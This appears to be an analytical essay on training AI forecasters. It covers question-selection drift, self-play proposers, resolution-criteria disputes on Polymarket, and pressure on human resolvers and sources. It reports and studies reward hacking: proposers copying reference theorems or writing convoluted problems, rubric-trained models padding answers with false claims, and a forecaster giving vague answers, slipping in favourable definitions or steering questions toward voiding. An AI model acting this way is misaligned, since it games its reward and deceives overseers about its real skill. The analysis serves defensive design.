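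In one task used by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore accept an extra squared error of at least 0.25 now to make part of its next problem trivial. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often made the trade. A manager who keeps the forecaster with the best record applies the same kind of selection.

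The other task was a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next round. The learners' training objective was immediate reward alone, so they should have defected. They did under a basic reinforcement learning method, but population-based training again often produced cooperation. This happened even when selection took place after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation between cooperating now and having cooperated in the previous round, which raises the learner's current reward.

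Their evidence for this explanation also suggests that crediting each answer separately may not be a reliable safeguard. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although it had no population and counted only immediate reward. Its consecutive moves tended to be the same, so it credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. A forecaster whose style changes slowly could benefit from a similar mistake if the trainer compared its scores across different questions.

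Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which rotates the learners among copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. In both simple tasks, this brought the results close to those of ordinary training, although up to 20 per cent cooperation remained with ten learners and selection at every step. It failed in a richer setting, a simulated news service where the articles shown to readers changed their interests and their loyalty. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner but also changed the readership faster, and the runs typically ended with only one type of reader. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate. The experimenters had built the possibility of shift into the simulation, so it gives little evidence of how often real services drift.

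Later theory by Oesterheld and colleagues also shows that the way training assigns credit matters. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studied language models trained on model-written text. Their output declined in quality and diversity, and the declines were associated with properties of the original human text. They were larger when its vocabulary was more varied and smaller when its meaning was more varied. The models were not rewarded for easy inputs, so a stream of model-written questions can narrow even without a reward for narrowing it.

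### The drift towards predictable subjects

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, the characters consider what a machine built to make accurate predictions might do. One fear is that it will push the world towards whatever is easy to predict. A line quoted in *Real-Life Examples*, "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome", refers to Orwell's image of tyranny.

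The real examples of such a push are weak. *Real-Life Examples* gives only one, the introduction of permanent surnames, which helped states tax and conscript people, and asks readers for better ones. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, also doubted that the machine would steer anything, because it might not identify itself in its model of the world.

A filter trained on the system's scores is enough to make the choice of questions drift, even if the system can't change the world or recognise itself. Suppose half the questions are about weather, with an average loss of 0.05, and half are about diplomacy, with a loss of 0.25. Each week the filter replaces a tenth of the remaining diplomacy questions with weather questions. After ten weeks, diplomacy makes up 17 per cent of the questions, and the average loss has fallen from 0.15 to 0.085. This fall is several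 times larger than the 0.012 gap between Turtel and colleagues' model and o1, although the system has not improved at forecasting either subject.

### Models that write their own problems

The best evidence on rewarding models for the questions they choose comes from mathematics and programming, where developers train one model to propose problems and another, or the same one, to solve them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both. The model writes small Python programs, and running them shows whether each problem is valid and what the correct answer is. The same model then tries to solve each problem several times. Its reward for proposing a problem is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise one minus the success rate.

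This rule removes the reward for easy problems. It gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver made eight attempts, one success would earn the proposer 0.875 and four successes would earn 0.5. R-Zero, another system from 2025, also favours problems near the limit of the solver's ability.

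A reward for difficulty can produce bad problems of a different kind. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model called the Conjecturer wrote theorems for another model, the solver, to prove. When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, it eventually collapsed into writing theorems with long, complicated conclusions, often many clauses joined by "or". These earned reward but were poor practice for the solver. Adding a second score, the "Guide", prevented the collapse by marking down inelegant problems with only a superficial connection to the theorem they were meant to help with. Under one training method, the solver's attempts also became so uniform that it solved most problems either always or never, so the Conjecturer ran out of reward and stopped learning.

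Some questions in that experiment were poor even though a program checked the proofs and the labels were correct. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls this kind of formal verification a "non-exploitable" training signal, which is a reasonable description for the solver's answers. But the paper also found that performance depended on proposing questions of suitable difficulty and sufficient variety, which a proof checker does not guarantee.

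*CompassPlay* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of degenerate question choice. Its proposer earns a reward if training on a problem it proposes would push the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a reference solution. In the theorem-proving experiment, the proposer could see the theorem whose proof served as the reference, so it could score well by repeating that theorem. By the 75th round of training, 96 per cent of the eligible problems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under a plain reward for difficulty, copying fell below 1 per cent by the 40th round. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The experimenters ran each method only once, but a gap between 96 per cent and less than 1 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

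A proposer has more room to exploit its reward when no program can check the answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct and gives the proposer a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree. This can happen because the problem is hard, or because it is vague and the solver interprets it differently from one attempt to the next.

None of these projects trained a proposer of forecasting questions, and their rewards would work badly for that task. A solver can often learn to solve a mathematics problem that it gets right half the time, but a forecasting question with the same hit rate may be a coin toss, where training won't improve the forecasts. A proposer rewarded for difficulty would fill the list with such questions, and one rewarded for low loss would fill it with questions whose answers are certain. Rewarding the gain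 over a baseline avoids both problems, but encourages the proposer to choose questions whose outcomes the system can determine.

### Questions that never get a label

FutureWorld dropped an average of 35.65 per cent of its questions because no label was available on time. Han and colleagues regret the waste, since many of these outcomes become available later. Dropping questions can also skew the mix of yes and no answers if one outcome is easier to find than the other. For example, a rocket launch is reported within minutes, but if the launch slips past its deadline, a search may find only an old page with no result.

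Let $q$ be the probability of the event, $c_1$ the share of yes cases for which the resolver finds a label, and $c_0$ the share of no cases. Among the questions that count, the proportion of yes labels is

$$\frac{c_1 q}{c_1 q + c_0(1-q)}.$$

Suppose 30 per cent of events happen, and the resolver finds a label for 90 per cent of the yes cases but only 55 per cent of the no cases. Then 27 of every 100 questions count as yes and 38.5 as no, so yes cases make up 41 per cent of the questions the trainer scores. The best-scoring answer moves from 0.30 to 0.41, although every label is correct. About 35 per cent of the questions go missing in this example, almost the same share as in FutureWorld, so the distortion can't be detected from the overall share of missing questions.

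A developer can check for an imbalance by returning to the dropped questions a week later and comparing their proportion of yes outcomes with that of the questions scored on time. FutureWorld's benchmark waits two days instead of one to get more labels. If an imbalance remains, weighting can correct it. In the example, the trainer would count each yes 1/0.9 times and each no 1/0.55 times, which restores the proportion of yes outcomes to 30 per cent. Someone has to estimate the two rates by resolving a random sample of the dropped questions by hand, and the correction assumes that each rate is similar across the questions being weighted.

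Dropping questions also creates an incentive if the system can affect which ones are dropped. A forecaster who answered 0.9 and sees that the event will not happen is about to lose 0.81, but escapes the loss if the question becomes void. Projects that train a proposer are stricter. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) removes tasks whose completion cannot be verified from the solver's training, and gives the proposer zero reward for them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains models to formulate optimisation problems, also gives no reward for invalid problems. It guarantees a minimum reward for simple but valid ones, so that the proposer isn't punished for starting with them. An all-or-nothing reward made performance worse.

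### Protections and what they cost

The strongest protection is to fix the question list before the system answers anything. Its answers and scores then can't affect which questions are asked, provided the people who write the list didn't rely on output from an earlier version of the system. But a fixed list becomes outdated. A list written in January contains nothing about a war that breaks out in March, and users may need forecasts about that war most.

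Drawing questions at random from an outside stream keeps them current. The developer has to record every draw, since redrawing an awkward batch would let the developer choose the questions again. The stream is also biased towards what people enjoy betting on if it comes from betting sites, which offer questions such as what executives will say on earnings calls. The developer therefore still has to screen out questions whose outcomes the system could determine.

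Separating the proposer from the answerer helps only if the proposer's reward does not depend on the answerer's average score. *CompassPlay* used separate models for theorem proving, and its proposer still copied because its own reward favoured copying. It is safer not to train the proposer at all, though this may lower the model's scores. In *CompassPlay*'s programming experiments, the model trained with no reward for proposing averaged 55.0 per cent on programming tests, against 56.9 with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward and 58.4 with CompassPlay's own. On mathematics tests it averaged 48.0 per cent, against 47.7 with the difficulty reward and 50.4 with CompassPlay's. The figures for no proposer reward come from a single run, so small differences mean little.

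Quotas by subject prevent weather questions from crowding out questions about diplomacy. FutureWorld assigns questions to subjects by keyword, balances the number in each subject, groups similar questions within each subject and takes one from each group. This method keeps some uninteresting questions and drops some good ones. It also allows easy questions within a subject, such as whether Dallas will stay above freezing in July. Adding a quota on baseline probability, for instance requiring a fifth of the questions to fall between 40 and 60 per cent, largely solves that problem.

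A default score for unresolved questions reduces the benefit of voiding them. With a default loss of 0.25, the forecaster who was about to lose 0.81 still reduces its loss by 0.56 if the question is void. Only the maximum loss of 1 removes the benefit in every case, but it also penalises a proposer when results are published late, and so pushes it towards questions about temperatures and share prices, which are always published on time. A default score does not correct the distortion from 0.30 to 0.41, because it adds the same amount whatever the system answered and so leaves the best answer unchanged. Correcting the distortion requires finding the missing labels or reweighting the others.

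The most useful warning sign is falling uncertainty in the question stream, measured by the average of $B(1-B)$, where $B$ is the probability given by an outside baseline. The system's own probabilities are unsuitable because they also become more extreme as it improves. If the share of questions with a baseline probability of 95 per cent rises from 20 to 60 per cent and the rest are at even odds, the average expected loss drops from 0.21 to 0.13 without any gain in skill. A second check is to score a frozen early version of the model on each week's questions. If its loss falls along with that of the current version, the questions have become easier. Han and colleagues avoided the problem by testing all nine versions of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day.

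Other signs are an increase in near-identical questions, longer and more convoluted questions, a growing share that a single person could settle, and more questions dropped after the system has answered them. A narrowing range of subjects is a more ambiguous sign, because *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* found that variety can shrink without any incentive. A developer can test whether the reward causes the narrowing by running the same proposer with its reward switched off and checking whether the range narrows just as fast.

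## Writing resolution criteria

Each question kept on the list needs rules for deciding its label. The resolver must decide anything the rules leave open, often after the event and perhaps after reading the system's answer. The gaps usually concern the key term, the date, the source, the threshold, later corrections, or cases nobody foresaw.

### Where the ambiguity lies

Key terms such as "suit", "launch" and "recognise" are clear in central cases but disputed in borderline ones. Dates are ambiguous because people may not be able to confirm an event until after the day it happens. Each of these two problems led to a large dispute on Polymarket, described below.

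A clearly named source can still cause trouble if it is wrong. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes a market on whether DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, would cut three billion dollars of diversity contracts before March. The rules relied on the website doge-tracker.com, which showed more than three billion. According to Protos, that figure rested on false claims by DOGE, so the resolvers had to choose between following the rules and following the facts. Criteria should state whether the source's figure counts even if it is wrong.

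An unstated threshold is the easiest gap to close. The Strategy question covered the sale of "any" bitcoin, so nobody argued about whether 32 coins out of more than 843,000 were enough. But people can also exploit an exact threshold. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts settle on the price at the end of each window. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports at second hand that Stanford researchers examined about 16,000 of these contracts and found bursts of buying or selling in the final seconds, followed by sharp reversals. A brief push was enough to change the label, even though the wording was unambiguous. Using the average price over a longer period would make such a push more expensive.

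Corrections matter most for statistics. Suppose a statistics office first reports that the economy shrank by 0.1 per cent, then three months later revises this to growth of 0.1 per cent. A question about whether the economy shrank then has two defensible answers, unless the criteria specify which release counts. Using the first release lets the system be rewarded sooner, but it also trains the system to predict the office's early errors.

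Unforeseen cases are harder to cover because no drafter can list them all. A company may merge, a summit may move online, or a website may close. The criteria can at least specify who decides such cases and when the question becomes void.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. People traded more than $200 million on it. During that period he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a matching set or a tie.

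Traders proposed both Yes and No as the outcome, and others challenged each proposal. The decision then passed to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes them as anonymous traders arguing in an online chatroom. The token holders chose No, although Protos notes that several news outlets had called the outfit a suit. Traders who had bet on Yes complained that a few people controlled the vote and that the reading was subjective. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, rejected the claims of manipulation.

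The argument was about the meaning of "suit", since everyone could see what he was wearing. A drafter could have defined a suit as a jacket and trousers of the same cloth, with or without a tie, so that the resolver had only the cloth to check. Another definition would count any outfit that two of three named news agencies called a suit in their own reporting. This is easier to check, but the answer would then depend on journalists' choice of words. The same outfit could be a suit under one definition and not the other, so a forecaster needs to know which one applies.

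### Did Strategy sell bitcoin by 31 May?

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is an American company known for buying and holding bitcoin. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026, lists a sale of 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about 2.5 million dollars. Polymarket had a question on whether the company would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The company sold within that deadline but disclosed the sale a day after it.

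The fullest account of the dispute comes from Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset financial firm that held Yes shares in this market. By its account, the market would resolve Yes if Strategy sold any of its bitcoin by 11.59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May. The main evidence would be information from Strategy and the public ledger of bitcoin transfers, with a consensus of credible reporting as a fallback. The rules set no deadline for that evidence to appear.

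After the filing, the market's probability of Yes jumped from 10 to about 80 per cent. One trader bought roughly 700,000 Yes shares at about 76 cents, expecting each to pay a dollar. At one o'clock that afternoon, Polymarket added a note to the market page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Within seconds, Yes shares fell below a cent. Traders twice challenged a proposed outcome of No, but the market, with 301 million dollars traded, resolved No after a final review.

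Traders who had bet on Yes argued that the question concerned the sale, which the company's filing dated to May. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes one of them: "A filing date and a transaction date are different things." Another, who claimed to have lost 500,000 dollars, pointed out that Polymarket had kept the market open on 1 June, when the result would already have been fixed if only evidence from May counted. Traders who had bet on No replied that nothing had confirmed a sale by the deadline, so the resolver had no basis for a Yes.

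Galaxy accepts that one can hold this view in good faith but points out that the original rules did not contain it either. The firm has a stake, but the wording supports its reading. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports that two traders made the same argument in a lawsuit they filed in a New York state court on 3 July. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* (2026), they allege that the note changed the question from whether Strategy had sold to whether anyone had publicly confirmed the sale.

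A drafter could easily have missed the gap. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of selling in each of four weeks and discloses any sale the following Monday. The probability that it sells within the four weeks is 18.5 per cent. The probability that it both sells and discloses the sale within that period is 14.3 per cent, because it would disclose a sale in the last week after the period ended. Few people would worry about a difference of four percentage points, but if the company does sell in the last week, one reading gives Yes and the other gives No. The contracts for 30 June and 31 December in the same series resolved Yes without dispute, because both the sale and its disclosure fell before those deadlines.

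A smaller gap in the filing is that its bitcoin figures stop at 4 p.m. on 31 May, almost eight hours before the question's deadline. The filing could therefore prove that a sale had happened in time, but if it had shown no sales, one could still have taken place in the remaining hours.

### How a rewarded system can exploit loose criteria

A system can respond to an unclear term by forecasting how the resolver will read it. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Zelenskyy will wear the disputed kind of outfit and a 40 per cent chance that the resolver will count it as a suit, and that he will wear nothing else that could count. The probability of a yes label is

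$$0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36.$$

Under the Brier loss, 0.36 is the best answer, and it is honest. Answering 0.9 would add about 0.29 to the expected loss. But the user learns little about the clothes from 0.36, because it could also mean a 36 per cent chance of an outfit that everyone would call a suit, or a 60 per cent chance of one that the resolver would accept 60 per cent of the time. The developer can get the missing information by asking one question about the jacket and trousers and another about the ruling.

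A system that replies in its own words can also exploit loose criteria by giving vague answers. If asked what two governments will agree at a summit, it might answer "a significant new commitment on energy". This answer would fit a treaty, a loan, or a joint statement that commits neither government to anything. If the criteria only require the answer to match what happened, even a careful resolver may have to accept it in all three cases.

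The system can also supply the definition that the resolver adopts. This can happen only if the resolver sees the answer and the criteria leave a term undefined. The system might write that a suit is "of course" a matching jacket and trousers, and the resolver, who needs some definition, might use that one. In the example, suppose a broad definition in the answer raises the chance that the outfit counts as a suit from 40 to 90 per cent. The probability of a yes label rises to 0.81, and the lowest possible expected loss falls from 0.230 to 0.154. A narrow definition that cuts the chance to 10 per cent lowers the probability of a yes to 0.09 and the loss to 0.082. The narrow definition gives the lower loss because it leaves less doubt about the label, so training would favour promoting whichever definition makes the label easier to predict.

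Polymarket's note added no facts about the sale, but its late interpretation of the criteria moved the price of Yes from about 80 cents to less than one cent. This shows how much an interpretation can matter, but not that an AI system could impose one, because the note came from the platform rather than a forecaster.

### Can readers of the rules foresee disputes?

If loose wording caused most disputes, a good reader should be able to pick out the risky questions in advance. Wen and colleagues tested whether four language models could predict which Polymarket events people would dispute, given only the rules and dates. In October 2025 they downloaded the records of 140,582 events and found 558 that users had disputed. They put nine of these in the prompt as examples, along with three undisputed events. They tested the models on the other 549 and an equal number of undisputed events drawn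 at random, so guessing would have been right half the time.

In a second experiment, five models acted as resolvers for the 259 disputed events that had a final outcome. Each model judged every event three times, using Polymarket's rules and a web search, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Disputes predicted correctly from the rules | Agreement with final rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.0% | 88.0% |
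| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 47.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | not tested | 71.4% |

The best model at predicting disputes, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught about a third of the disputed events and wrongly flagged a fifth of the others. The 57 per cent figure overstates how well it would do in practice, because only 0.4 per cent of all events ended in a dispute. At the same error rates, a drafter would have to review about 150 flagged questions to find one that people would later dispute.

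Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the rules does not seem to be decisive, and that disputes arise mainly from changing facts, conflicting reports and late confirmation. The second claim is plausible, but their experiment does not establish it. They tested whether models could recognise risky wording, and wording can cause a dispute without looking risky. The Strategy rules seemed clear until a sale fell in the last week of the month. Better rules would have prevented the dispute, though few readers would have noticed the gap.

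The comparison has other weaknesses. Someone has to care enough to object, so a vague question with little money on it may never be disputed. The researchers drew the undisputed events at random and did not match them by trading volume. GPT-4o's score of 40 per cent is also odd, because chance alone would rarely produce a score that low on 1,098 events. Reversing its answers would have given 60 per cent, better than any model achieved, so the rules or dates may contain a signal that GPT-4o interpreted the wrong way round. A better test of drafting would give stricter rules to a random half of a batch of questions and count the disputes in each half.

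The high agreement with final rulings may come partly from copying. Only the prompt restricted the models to information from before the vote, so a model may have found a report of the ruling and repeated it. A model can also agree with a ruling that is wrong. In a case like Strategy's, it would score a point for No even if the better reading of the rules was Yes. Still, if models can often work out how resolvers will rule, a rewarded forecaster may learn to do so too, which makes answers like 0.36 more likely.

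These results suggest that drafters can't reliably tell whether a question is clear by rereading it. Testing it on imagined outcomes is more promising, because the Strategy gap becomes obvious as soon as someone imagines a sale on 30 May. Some disputes will come from events nobody imagined, so criteria also need a rule for handling those.

### When a good judge applies bad criteria

Developers sometimes replace a single outcome with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for judging a free-text answer. A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when a model is trained to maximize that total. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier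 and once with a strong one. Three leading models from different companies, not used in training, served as a reference panel.

With the weak verifier, much of the apparent progress came from marking errors. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit. On medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one.

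Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare answers from the original model and the model trained with the strong verifier. On medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained model's answer 85.8 per cent of the time when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original's 78.4 per cent of the time when it judged the same answers without the rubric. The judges were the same, so their ability to apply rules cannot explain the reversal, and the criteria must have rewarded something other than a good answer.

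On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics gave 90.2 per cent of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6 per cent to correctness or to things it should avoid. The model learned to include more, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, since they did not change the weights to see whether the problem disappeared. They also trained only once in each setting, and the judgements without a rubric came from language models, which may be biased. But such a large reversal is hard to explain if the rubrics measured quality well.

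Forecasting questions can have the same fault. If the criteria for a product launch are a press release, a product page and a price, a company can meet all of them before anyone can buy the product. Even an accurate resolver will then record a yes. The question writer can fix this by stating what does not count as a launch, such as taking reservations.

In the study, the most common marking error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. Drafters can reduce this risk by splitting a criterion such as "the minister resigns and leaves parliament" into two separate checks.

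### Narrowing free-text answers

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) limit vague answers by writing questions that require a specific kind of answer. Their training set, OpenForesight, has about 52,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. Each answer must be unique and short, usually one to three words, and cannot be a number. Most answers are names of people or places.

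One of their questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The source is an official announcement from the Ukrainian parliament, the date is the day of the vote, and the answer must be the person's full name as the announcement gives it. The recorded answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. A second language model checks whether the forecaster's answer means the same as the recorded one, so leaving out a middle name doesn't matter.

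The scoring rule shows why the format matters. The system gives an answer and a probability $q$ that it is correct. It scores $1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer matches and $-q^2$ if it does not. If the true probability of a match is $p$, the best policy is to state $q=p$, and the expected score is then

$$p\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)-(1-p)p^2=p^2.$$

A specific name with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.09 on average, while "a senior politician", with a 95 per cent chance of passing as correct, earns about 0.90. Chandak and colleagues also add a point for every correct answer, which widens the gap. The rule rewards honest probabilities, but it doesn't stop a system from giving an answer so broad that it is almost certain to match. Requiring a full name prevents this and leaves the system no room to argue for a particular reading of the question.

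Even with this format, Chandak and colleagues' filter rejected 60 per cent of the draft questions, most often because the source article did not clearly settle them. The sample question also has no rule for a postponed parliamentary vote. OpenForesight does not need one, because the article already contains the answer, but a live question would.

### A drafting procedure

The procedure below combines lessons from these cases with proposals from Galaxy, which wants platforms to fix the criteria before betting starts and to state whether the event or its confirmation must meet the deadline. It has not been tested as a whole. The example is an invented question from a commuter whose usual bridge is closed for repairs:

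> Will Harbour Bridge reopen by the summer?

To define the event, the drafter first asks the commuter what she wants to know, which is whether she will be able to drive to work. "Reopen" could mean opening a footpath or a bus lane, or holding a ceremony, so the drafter replaces it with "carry private cars in both directions" and adds that opening the bridge only to buses, cyclists or pedestrians does not count.

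A bridge that opens for an hour and closes again is little use to her, so the drafter sets the threshold at 24 hours without a closure.

**The event and the evidence need separate deadlines.** "By the summer" becomes "by 23:59 local time on 30 June 2027". If the bridge opens at 20:00 on 30 June, the 24 hours end after the deadline, so the question must state that the whole period has to fall before it. The resolver may use evidence that appears up to noon on 14 July. This cut-off rule would have settled the Strategy dispute.

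**Resolution criteria should name a source and a fallback.** For a question about a bridge, for example, the resolver first checks the city's online road log. If the log has no entries for the bridge, the resolver uses reports from two named local newspapers, which must agree. The resolver saves a copy of the log at the cut-off and ignores later corrections, unless the city had admitted the error by the cut-off, in which case the corrected entry counts.

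The question is annulled only if the log has no entries and the newspapers do not settle the matter. If the log covers the period and shows no opening, the label is no. This rule keeps questions whose answer is no from being annulled more often than questions whose answer is yes. The label is also no if a decision is made to demolish the bridge, because the commuter still can't drive across it.

**Drafters should ask two independent readers to resolve invented cases.** The readers shouldn't discuss the cases or see any forecasts. Suppose that in one case only one lane is open, and temporary lights let cars through from each side in turn. One reader answers yes because cars cross in both directions, and the other answers no because they can't do so at the same time. The commuter can still drive to work, so the drafter adds that taking turns on one lane counts.

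Agreement between two readers is only weak evidence that the wording is clear. If a fifth of readers would interpret the wording differently from the rest, two readers will disagree only 32 per cent of the time, while a group of five will include some disagreement 67 per cent of the time. Important questions therefore justify using more readers and testing the wording on a wide range of invented cases, including events just before the deadline and conflicting sources.

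The final question reads:

> Will Harbour Bridge carry private cars in both directions for 24 hours without a closure, all between 1 March 2027 and 23:59 local time on 30 June 2027? Cars alternating on a single lane qualify, but opening only to buses, cyclists or pedestrians does not. The resolver uses the city's road log as it stands at noon on 14 July 2027, including any corrections made by then. If the log has no entries for the bridge between 1 March and 30 June, the resolver uses reports published in the two named newspapers by the same deadline. If these are missing or disagree, the question is void. If the log covers the period and shows no qualifying opening, the label is no.

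**The drafter should lock the resolution criteria before the system answers.** If a gap appears later, the drafter can fix it in future questions but not in this one. The resolver decides the open case from the existing text and records the reason. If the text supports both readings equally, the resolver voids the question. The system could gain from this exception by creating doubt, so the resolver should not see the forecast before deciding.

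### What strict criteria cost

The rewritten question is much easier to resolve, but it captures less of what the commuter cares about. If a single lane opens with a two-hour queue, the label is yes, but she still can't get to work on time. A question about her journey would serve her better, but it would need a traffic measurement, a typical departure time and a rule for days with accidents, each of which gives the resolver one more thing to get wrong.

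Strict criteria also change which questions are kept. Chandak and colleagues filtered their questions by type of answer, removing those with numeric answers, which cut the set from about 150,500 to 62,300. This removed any question about how many people a policy would affect or how much it would cost. They also left out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A developer who accepts only questions with a quick and undisputed answer will collect many about appointments, temperatures and prices, and few about whether a peace agreement has improved people's lives.

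A developer can partly make up for this by asking several narrow questions that each cover part of a broad one. For a peace agreement, these might cover the number of reported attacks, the reopening of a border crossing and the return of refugees. The system can still score well on all of them while missing something important that nobody thought to ask about. The developer can also ask the system the broad question and have people read the answer, without using their judgement as a reward.

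## People as resolvers, and what a stake does to them

Even well-drafted criteria have to be applied, and for questions about politics, war or business, a person often does this. Four things can lead a human resolver to depart from the evidence. The system's answer may contain an argument that convinces him. Someone may pay or threaten him. Someone may put pressure on the newspaper or office whose reports he uses. Or he may already stand to gain from one of the labels, through a bet, a bonus or his job, in which case nobody needs to approach him.

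All four change the resolver's error rates, $a$ for false yes labels and $b$ for false no labels, but they need different remedies. A developer can outweigh a small stake by paying the resolver well, but good pay does nothing against an argument the resolver sincerely believes. The evidence about money and threats comes from prediction markets, where bettors can win large sums if a label favors them, and the evidence about persuasion comes from experiments with language models.

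### A reporter whose article could settle a bet

On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit a wooded area about 500 metres from homes outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported on the paper's live blog that it had landed in open ground and injured nobody. He did not know that people had bet more than 14 million dollars on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. He gives his account in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026).

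Under its rules, the market resolved to yes if a missile struck Israeli soil, but an intercepted missile did not count, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage. The label therefore depended on whether a warhead or only debris had come down. Fabian's report supported yes, and people who had bet on no wanted him to change it.

The first email politely asked Fabian to correct his report, claiming that the town and the ambulance service had already corrected theirs. Fabian replied that the military's information and a video of the huge explosion both pointed to a warhead. A man calling himself Daniel then sent several more emails asking for a correction. Someone circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian seemed to confirm the interception and promise a change. A journalist at another outlet passed on a similar request from an acquaintance, who admitted he had placed bets and offered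 the journalist part of his winnings for persuading Fabian.

Over the weekend the messages turned into threats. Someone calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost him and others 900,000 dollars, gave details about Fabian's family, set deadlines by the minute and offered him money to change the report. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Fabian was frightened enough to consider it. He left the report unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

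Fabian had no vote on the label, but a resolver who copies what a source reports also copies its errors, so anyone who can change the source can change the label. A developer who checks the resolvers for bribes and conflicts of interest also has to check the people behind the evidence source.

Adding more sources helps only if they gather their own facts. "Daniel" complained that another publication was already quoting Fabian's report, so two news outlets might have satisfied a rule requiring them to agree while both relying on one reporter. To guard against forgeries like the screenshot, the resolver should open the source directly and save a copy, and not accept anyone's image of it.

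The invented question about Harbour Bridge counted any correction the city made before the cut-off, which gives anyone with a stake in the answer until then to pressure the city into making one. Ignoring all corrections removes the motive for that pressure but leaves honest mistakes uncorrected. A compromise is to accept a correction only if the source explains what new evidence led to it.

This single attempt failed, so we can't tell from it how often such pressure works. Reporters who give in are unlikely to write about it, and Fabian worries that some colleagues might accept a share of the winnings. An AI system that can send email could easily write the first, polite message.

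### How UMA decides a dispute

Polymarket passes its disputed questions to UMA, the service whose token holders ruled on Zelenskyy's suit. According to UMA's documentation, someone proposes a label and deposits a bond. For a set period, anyone who thinks the label is wrong can dispute it by depositing their own bond. If nobody does, the label stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. UMA says 99.8 per cent of requests end this way.

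A disputed label goes to a vote among people who have staked UMA tokens (locked them up in the voting system). Each token carries equal weight, so a large holder has many votes. Voters submit their choices secretly over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. A label wins if at least 65 per cent of all staked tokens support it. Otherwise, the vote moves to another round. The side that loses the dispute forfeits its bond. Stakers who vote with the minority or do not vote lose some of their tokens to the majority.

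Secret voting makes it harder to copy other people's votes, but the penalty still depends on how the majority votes, even if the majority is wrong. A voter who believes the correct label is yes but expects most tokens to be voted for no can protect her own tokens by voting no.

UMA raised its threshold for accepting a result from a simple majority to 65 per cent. This makes a false label harder to force through, but it also lets holders of just over 35 per cent of the staked tokens block any result, including a correct one, which used to take half.

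UMA's main defence against corruption is the value of its token. Anyone who forces through a false label must hold a lot of tokens, which would lose value once people stopped trusting the votes. Nobody can withdraw staked tokens for a week. The defence works only if the loss exceeds the winnings. Suppose a holder has $2 million in tokens and expects a bad ruling to cut the token's price by a fifth. He would lose $400,000, less than half of what "Haim" claimed to have at risk. When the dispute is about the meaning of "suit", the price may not fall at all, since nobody can prove the vote was wrong.

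### Voters with money on the result

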